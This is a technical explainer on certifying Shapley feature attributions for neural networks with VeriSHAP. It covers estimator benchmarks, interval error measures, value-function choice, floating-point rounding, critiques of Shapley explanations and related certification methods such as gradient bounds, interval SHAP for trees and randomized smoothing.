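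Running the estimator 100 times measures the spread of the estimates, and averaging the 100 independent estimates also reduces their random error by a factor of ten. The experiment shows the errors of individual runs, so it understates the accuracy available for the time in the table.

The memory limit is also avoidable. Permutation sampling needs only one running total per feature. A regression with 25 coefficients can process its sample in batches, keeping a 25 × 25 table of sums and a short list of totals. The *Adalina* algorithm needs memory proportional only to the number of features. Fitting a tree ensemble in batches is harder because the algorithm normally goes through the whole sample many times.

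Datasets of this size are an awkward test for estimators. By the earlier estimate, enumerating all the coalitions in batches would take 25, 46 and 175 seconds, which is less time than 100 repetitions of any of the four estimators, and would give exact values. A comparison on datasets like Annealing and Sonar, where enumeration is not an option, would be more interesting, but the estimators' exact errors there are unknown.

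### Using certified values to test estimators

People who develop estimators need exact attributions to measure errors against. In the November 2026 benchmark, every problem with more than 20 features uses a tree ensemble, because trees have a fast exact algorithm. An estimator that is accurate on trees may be less accurate on neural networks, and VeriSHAP can provide reference values for those networks.

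Boetius and colleagues ran each estimator 100 times with the training mean as the only baseline and compared the results with VeriSHAP's exact values. Leverage SHAP had a lower mean squared error than KernelSHAP, in line with earlier results on smaller problems. LinearMSR was nearly as accurate as Leverage SHAP.

TreeMSR's relative performance varied by dataset. Its results on Obesity and Auto resembled those on Mushroom, while its results on Steel resembled those on German. Regression MSR's performance also varied in the benchmark, where its error was less than half of Leverage SHAP's on DINOv2 but almost four times as large on Crime. With Crime's 101 features, 2,048 coalitions may be too few to fit a flexible model. The large error there can't be due to trees imitating neural networks poorly, since the Crime model is itself a tree ensemble.

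Leverage SHAP also beat KernelSHAP on all 15 problems in the benchmark. Paired sampling may explain part of that advantage, because the benchmark used it for Leverage SHAP but not for KernelSHAP.

With a single baseline, enumeration in batches could have provided the reference values for every dataset in these tests without VeriSHAP. Even for Steel, where VeriSHAP did not finish, enumeration would take 134 million runs of the network, not many more than the 105 million that ExactSHAP made for German in nine seconds. Certified results become hard to replace at around 40 features, where VeriSHAP usually provides an interval instead of an exact value.

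### Testing against an interval

A certified interval [L, U] limits how large an estimator's error can be. For an estimate a, the true error is at most the distance from a to the farther endpoint. It is at least the distance from a to the interval, which is zero if a lies inside it.

For Steel, Boetius and colleagues instead measured the distance from the estimate to the nearer end of the interval, even if the estimate lies inside it. They call this measure optimistic. The table compares these quantities for feature 1 of the running example, where the interval is [1, 2] and the exact attribution is 1.5.

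| Estimate | Least possible error | Optimistic error | True error | Greatest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 2.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

The optimistic error is not a strict lower limit on the true error. If the true value is 1.5, an estimate of 1.5 gets an optimistic error of 0.5, while an estimate of 1.0 gets zero. The optimistic error can exceed the true error by at most the half-range, so this flaw matters little when the interval is much narrower than the errors under study. It matters most for the best estimators, whose estimates often lie inside the interval. Setting the optimistic error to zero for those estimates would give a true lower limit.

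A certified interval can also show which of two estimators is more accurate on a feature without determining the error of either. Suppose the interval for feature 1 is [1, 2] and the estimators give 1.9 and 2.2. The first could be off by up to 0.9 and the second by 0.2 to 1.2, so their possible errors overlap. But every number in [1, 2] is closer to 1.9 than to 2.2, so the first estimate is certainly better.

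The same idea works for all the features together. If the two estimators give aᵢ and bᵢ, the difference between their total squared errors is

Σ (aᵢ − φᵢ)² − Σ (bᵢ − φᵢ)² = Σ (aᵢ² − bᵢ²) − 2 · Σ φᵢ · (aᵢ − bᵢ)

The squares of φᵢ cancel, so the difference is linear in the unknown attributions. It is largest when each φᵢ equals Lᵢ if aᵢ is greater than bᵢ, and Uᵢ otherwise. If this maximum is negative, the first estimator has the smaller total squared error, whatever the exact attributions are.

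Certified intervals can also test an estimator's confidence intervals. A confidence interval that doesn't overlap the certified interval must miss the exact attribution, and one that contains the whole certified interval must include it. Over many runs, the share of definite inclusions is a lower limit on how often the confidence intervals include the exact attribution, and the share of runs that aren't definite misses is an upper limit. If 12% of several thousand runs are definite misses, the method's 95% intervals are too narrow, even though the exact attribution is unknown.

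## What a certificate covers and what it leaves out

A VeriSHAP interval [L, U] is guaranteed to contain the exact attribution φᵢ for one network with fixed weights, one input, one output and one value function. If any of these changes, the new exact attribution can lie outside the interval.

The networks that Boetius and colleagues tested end in a linear layer, so the attributions are for raw scores rather than probabilities. A classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between its scores, so if a feature adds 1 to all ten scores of a digit classifier, its attribution for the "4" score is 1, but it has no effect on the probability of a "4".

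### The choice of value function

With a background dataset, the guarantee covers only the rows in that dataset, and the attribution for the full training data may differ. If the single-baseline attributions have a standard deviation of 20% of the output, their average over 100 rows has a standard error of 2%. A certified interval with a half-width of 1% could then easily miss the attribution for the full training data.

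Users may not know which background rows their software used. According to CRAN, the R package *kernelshap* draws 200 rows at random if the user does not supply any. Since version 0.52.0, the SHAP library has logged a message when it samples from the background data (SHAP, *Release notes*, 2026). Reproducing a certified interval requires the exact rows, so it makes sense to store them with the interval.

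The conditional value function can change an attribution far more than a new sample of rows would. Suppose the training data for the three-feature network consists of four equally common inputs: (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1). Features 1 and 3 are always equal. The exact attributions for the input (1, 1, 1) are:

| Value function | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
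| All-zeros baseline | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Mean baseline (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1.25 | 1 | −0.25 |
| Background of all four inputs | 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Conditional, same four inputs | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.33 |

In the conditional version, a coalition's value is the average output over only the rows that match the explained input on the coalition's features. For {3}, those rows are (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1), with outputs of 0 and 2, so v({3}) = 1.

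Feature 3 lowers the output under the first three value functions but raises it under the conditional one. The conditional value function also makes feature 2 the most important. A zero-width interval at −0.5 for feature 3 would be correct for the all-zeros baseline but have the wrong sign for the conditional attribution.

The disagreement comes from the neuron ReLU(x₁ − x₃), which is always zero on the training data. The first three value functions activate it by combining feature values from different inputs. For example, the coalition {1} with the all-zeros baseline produces (1, 0, 0), which never occurs in the data. The conditional value function avoids such inputs, but it gives feature 3 credit for revealing the value of feature 1.

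A developer who wants to know how the network responds to each input would use the background version, while someone who wants to know what each feature reveals about the output would use the conditional one. The *shapr* developers identified the problem of dependent features in 2018 and built their package around conditional attributions.

Boetius and colleagues suggest extending VeriSHAP to other value functions in future work. A conditional value function would be difficult because the weight of each background row depends on the coalition, so a branch would no longer have one fixed average. A simple sound bound would run from the lowest lower bound of any row to the highest upper bound, which is usually much wider than the interval from averaging the rows' bounds. The guarantee would also depend on an estimated model of how the features are related.

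### Rounding errors

The theorems behind VeriSHAP assume exact arithmetic, but computers round most results. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so each operation can have a relative error of up to about 6 × 10⁻⁸. If rounding raises a lower bound, the interval can miss the exact attribution.

The standard remedy is outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Neither the VeriSHAP paper nor the README in sen-uni-kn's repository mentions it. The reported results suggest that the code uses ordinary rounding, because VeriSHAP prunes a branch only when the two bounds are equal, and with outward rounding they rarely would be, even for a single coalition. But the code could instead round outward and treat nearly equal bounds as equal.

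In the handwritten digit experiment, VeriSHAP updates each running total with one subtraction and one addition per iteration, or about 1,000 operations in 512 iterations. If it uses 32-bit numbers, the default in the JAX library it is written in, rounding in these operations can shift a bound by at most about 0.006% of the largest running total. Rounding inside the network and in the sums over each batch adds to this error.

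Errors of that size hardly matter for a half-range of 1%, but the "exact" values are exact only up to rounding. The errors could matter more if the first bounds are thousands of times larger than the output, because the early rounding errors are then larger. Keeping the running totals as 64-bit numbers would make the error they contribute negligible.

Outward rounding would still leave some errors uncovered, because the network also rounds when it runs. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that an interval can contain the network's exact-arithmetic output but not the output the computer produces.

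The order of additions is enough to cause this. The exact sum of 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴ is 1, but 32-bit arithmetic can give two answers:

- Adding 2²⁴ and −2²⁴ first gives 0, and adding 1 gives the correct result. Nothing needs rounding, so a verifier that uses this order gets the interval [1, 1].
- Adding 2²⁴ and 1 first gives 2²⁴, because the next available number is 2²⁴ + 2. The final result is 0, which is outside [1, 1].

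A verifier that used the second order with outward rounding would get [0, 2], which contains both answers. In general, Szász and colleagues show that outward rounding covers the computer's sum if the verifier adds the numbers in the same order and with the same precision. Matching the order is hard on hardware where it can change from run to run.

Few networks add numbers of such different sizes, so the discrepancy is normally tiny at 32 bits. It grows at lower precision. A common 16-bit format has 11 significant binary digits, so each operation can be off by about 0.05%. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) warns that guarantees proved in exact arithmetic can fail in floating point, especially at low precision.

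One way to account for rounding is to verify the program that runs the network instead of an idealised model of it. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests general software verifiers on such programs, and reports that they scale poorly to large networks and seem to give many incorrect results in some settings. Another way is to include rounding in the definition of the bounds. LeanDojo's *TorchLean API* does this for IBP and CROWN on two-layer networks in Lean, a language for writing computer-checked proofs.

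### Objections to Shapley attributions

An exact attribution may still be a poor explanation. Boetius and colleagues acknowledge several critiques of Shapley explanations, including those by Huang and Marques-Silva and by Kumar and colleagues. They say they are only providing a way to compute exact Shapley values, not defending the axioms behind them.

Huang and Marques-Silva compare attributions with sufficient sets of features. A set is sufficient if fixing the values of its features guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to a sufficient set that contains no smaller sufficient set. They object that a relevant feature can have an attribution of zero while an irrelevant feature has a nonzero one.

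A small network shows how this can happen:

f(x) = 4 − 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 4·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Suppose both features are 0 or 1, the background consists of all four possible inputs, and the input to explain is (1, 1). The output is 1 whenever x₁ = 1, so feature 1 alone is sufficient and feature 2 is irrelevant. When x₁ = 0, the output is 0 if x₂ = 1 and 4 if x₂ = 0.

| Coalition | Outputs to average | v(S) |
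|---|---|---|
| none | 1, 1, 0, 4 | 1.5 |
| {1} | 1, 1 | 1 |
| {2} | 1, 0 | 0.5 |
| {1, 2} | 1 | 1 |

Feature 1 lowers the value by 0.5 when it joins first and raises it by 0.5 when it joins second, so its attribution is 0. Feature 2 has an attribution of −0.5. VeriSHAP would certify both numbers, but the certified zero would not mean that feature 1 doesn't matter.

Shapley attributions divide the difference between the output and its average, here 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, among the features. They are not meant to identify what guarantees the output, but they can still mislead a user who reads them as a ranking of importance.

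Another reply is to keep the Shapley formula but change the value function. If v(S) is the share of background rows for which the output stays at 1, the four values become ½, 1, ½ and 1. The attributions are then ½ for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2, which agrees with the analysis by sufficient sets. Neural network verifiers can also certify sufficient sets directly, without Shapley values.

Kumar and colleagues question whether Shapley attributions suit the purposes people have for explanations. One purpose is deciding what to change. In the three-feature network, setting either feature 1 or feature 2 to 0 lowers the output from 2 to 0, although their attributions relative to the all-zeros baseline are 1.5 and 1. Setting feature 3 to 0 raises the output by 1, twice the size of its attribution. Someone who wants to know the effect of a specific change can run the network on the changed input.

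In another of the cited critiques, Slack and colleagues show that a developer can deliberately build a classifier that discriminates against real applicants but behaves harmlessly on the unrealistic mixtures that SHAP evaluates. Certified bounds would not expose this, because the exact attributions are misleading.

### Retraining and correlated features

Two networks can make identical predictions on all the available data and have very different attributions. On the four training inputs above, the three-feature network gives the same outputs as 2·ReLU(x₂ + x₃ − 1), which uses feature 3 in place of feature 1. With the all-zeros baseline, their attributions for (1, 1, 1) are:

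| Network | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + ReLU(x₁ − x₃) | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 2·ReLU(x₂ + x₃ − 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Feature 1 drops from first place to zero, and feature 3 changes sign. The training data gives no reason to prefer either network, so the random starting weights could determine which one training produces. A certified interval for the first network is correct for that network but does not apply to the second.

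Grouping the correlated features removes the disagreement in this example. If features 1 and 3 always join a coalition together, every coalition corresponds to an input from the training data, where the two networks agree. In both networks, the pair then has an attribution of 1 and so does feature 2. Real features are rarely perfect copies of each other, so grouping would usually only reduce the disagreement.

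A user could also retrain the network several times, compute certified intervals for each version, and report the range from the lowest lower bound to the highest upper bound. This range is guaranteed only for those versions, and the Shapley values of another retrained version may fall outside it.

### Gradient bounds for changing inputs or weights

Some other methods compute intervals that hold for a whole set of inputs or models. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo and colleagues, 2022) bounds the input gradient, the rate at which the loss or an output changes with each feature. Many explanation methods use this gradient.

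Given a range for each input or weight, the method works as follows:

1. A forward pass with IBP computes a range for each neuron.
2. These ranges limit the slope of each activation function, as in VeriSHAP's smears rule for choosing splits.
3. A backward pass multiplies the ranges of weights and slopes, from the output back to the inputs. When it multiplies two intervals, the new bounds are the smallest and largest of the four products of their end points.

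Ordinary IBP multiplies fixed weights by uncertain inputs. Here both factors can be uncertain, so the method needs a product of two interval matrices. Let A have centre A₀ and half-width Aᵣ, and let B have centre B₀ and half-width Bᵣ. Every possible product AB then lies within

A₀B₀ ± (|A₀|·Bᵣ + Aᵣ·|B₀| + Aᵣ·Bᵣ)

To see why, we can write A = A₀ + E and B = B₀ + F, where the entries of E and F are at most Aᵣ and Bᵣ in absolute value. Then AB = A₀B₀ + A₀F + EB₀ + EF, and the three terms in the formula bound the last three terms here.

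In the three-feature network, feature 2 affects the output only through the first neuron. The gradient of the output with respect to feature 2 at (1, 1, 1) is the product of the weight into that neuron, 1, and the weight out of it, 2. The neuron stays active if every weight and bias can vary by up to 10%. The formula gives a radius of 1·0.2 + 0.1·2 + 0.1·0.2 = 0.42, so the gradient lies in [1.58, 2.42], which is slightly wider than the true range of [1.62, 2.42].

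If the weights are fixed and each input can vary by 0.1, the second neuron may switch on or off. The gradient lies in [2, 3] for feature 1, stays at 2 for feature 2, and lies in [−1, 0] for feature 3.

The certificate guarantees that no input or weight setting within the given ranges can produce a gradient outside the computed intervals. Computing them takes about as long as four forward passes. The intervals do not bound Shapley attributions, which depend on a baseline that may be far from the explained input. For example, feature 2 has a gradient of 2 but an attribution of 1.

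The group also added the total width of the gradient intervals to the training loss. Minimising it makes the network closer to linear around each training input. In their experiments on financial, digit and medical data, this was the only training method that consistently produced useful certificates:

- For a fully connected digit classifier, they proved that no possible image could move the gradient map to any of 20 target patterns near the corners. Accuracy fell by about two percentage points for every 0.01 added to the input range during training.
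- On images of skin conditions and chest X-rays, they certified many explanations against input changes of 0.025 and weight changes of 2.5%. Accuracy fell by 5% and 3%, respectively.
- An ordinary network for chest X-rays resisted actual attacks well, but the bounds were too loose to certify it.

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) point out in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* that the gradients of even small convolutional networks can change enormously within a small region if nothing in their training prevents it. One version of their method uses certified gradient bounds during training to stop a network from relying on features that people have marked as irrelevant.

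### Shapley intervals for uncertain trees

In *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ask how much a tree's Shapley attributions could change if a few more training examples were added. They keep the tree's structure fixed and vary only the values at its leaves.

A leaf with N training examples, n of them in the target class, outputs n/N. If m more examples with unknown labels reach the leaf, its output can range from n/(N + m) to (n + m)/(N + m). For a leaf with 20 positives out of 60, one extra example gives a range of about 0.328 to 0.344.

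The user chooses only the total number of extra examples, s, and the method considers every way of distributing them among the leaves. This is manageable because each attribution is a weighted sum of the leaf values:

φᵢ = Σ a · w, summed over the leaves

Here w is a leaf's value and a is a coefficient that depends on the tree, the explained input and the background data. For the lower bound, adding m examples to a leaf reduces the attribution by at most

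c · m/(N + m)

where c = a·w if a is positive and c = |a|·(1 − w) if a is negative. Each additional example in the same leaf has a smaller effect than the one before. The best strategy is therefore greedy: the algorithm assigns one example at a time to the leaf where it would lower the attribution the most. The upper bound works the same way.

The interval is exact for a single tree. For a random forest, the algorithm may combine leaves from different trees that no single input could reach together, so the interval can be wider than necessary but remains sound. Zhu and colleagues also propose averaging the end points over random placements of the examples, which gives narrower intervals that do not cover every placement.

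In a test on diabetes data with s = 2, one patient's glucose level had an attribution of magnitude 0.137, with an interval of [0.133, 0.141]. Body mass index had a magnitude of 0.130, with an interval of [0.122, 0.135]. These intervals overlap, so comparing them does not show which feature is more important. Both lie entirely above the interval for age, [0.053, 0.073].

Retraining can also change a tree's structure, and the intervals do not account for this. To test whether the intervals are still informative, Zhu's group retrained each model 100 times on resampled data and measured how much each attribution varied. The rank correlation between this variation and the interval width was 0.36 to 0.57 for single trees and 0.80 to 0.92 for random forests. For forests, the intervals are therefore a good guide to which attributions are least stable. But a correlation does not show that the intervals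 contain the retrained models' attributions.

### Certifying pixel attributions by smoothing

Randomized smoothing can certify an attribution map without examining the network's internal structure. It computes the attribution map for many copies of an image, each with different Gaussian noise added, and records whether each pixel ranks among the most important, for example in the top 20%. The smoothed map shows the majority result for each pixel.

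If the majority result has a probability of at least p > ½ under the noise, it stays the same for any change to the image with a Euclidean length below

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is about 0.32. On a 28×28 image, this corresponds to changing every pixel by about 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1.

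The formula is exact, but the program has to estimate p from a finite number of noisy images. The certificate therefore holds only with high probability, such as 99.9%. It also applies only to the smoothed map, which may be less detailed than the original.

| Method | What can vary | What it bounds | Is the guarantee certain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriSHAP | Nothing | Shapley attributions of a neural network | Yes, apart from rounding |
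| Robust explanation constraints | Inputs or weights, within given ranges | Input gradients | Yes, apart from rounding |
| Interval-valued SHAP | Leaf values, through s extra examples | Shapley attributions of trees | Yes, for a fixed tree structure and all placements |
| Randomized smoothing | The input, within a given distance | Whether a pixel ranks among the most important in a smoothed map | No, it holds with high probability |

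None of these methods bounds the Shapley attributions of a neural network whose weights can vary, but one could extend VeriSHAP to do so. Theorem 3.1 only requires bounds that hold for every coalition in a branch. If these bounds also hold for every weight setting within given ranges, which the interval matrix product ensures, the final interval contains the network's attribution under each of those settings.

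In the three-feature network, letting the first neuron's output weight vary from 1.8 to 2.2 puts feature 1's attribution in [1.4, 1.6]. Splitting cannot narrow this interval, because the attribution varies across all of it. Such an interval could cover small weight changes, such as those from storing weights at lower precision, but retraining can change the weights much more. In the retraining example, the second network's weights are far outside these ranges, and it gives feature 1 an attribution of 0.
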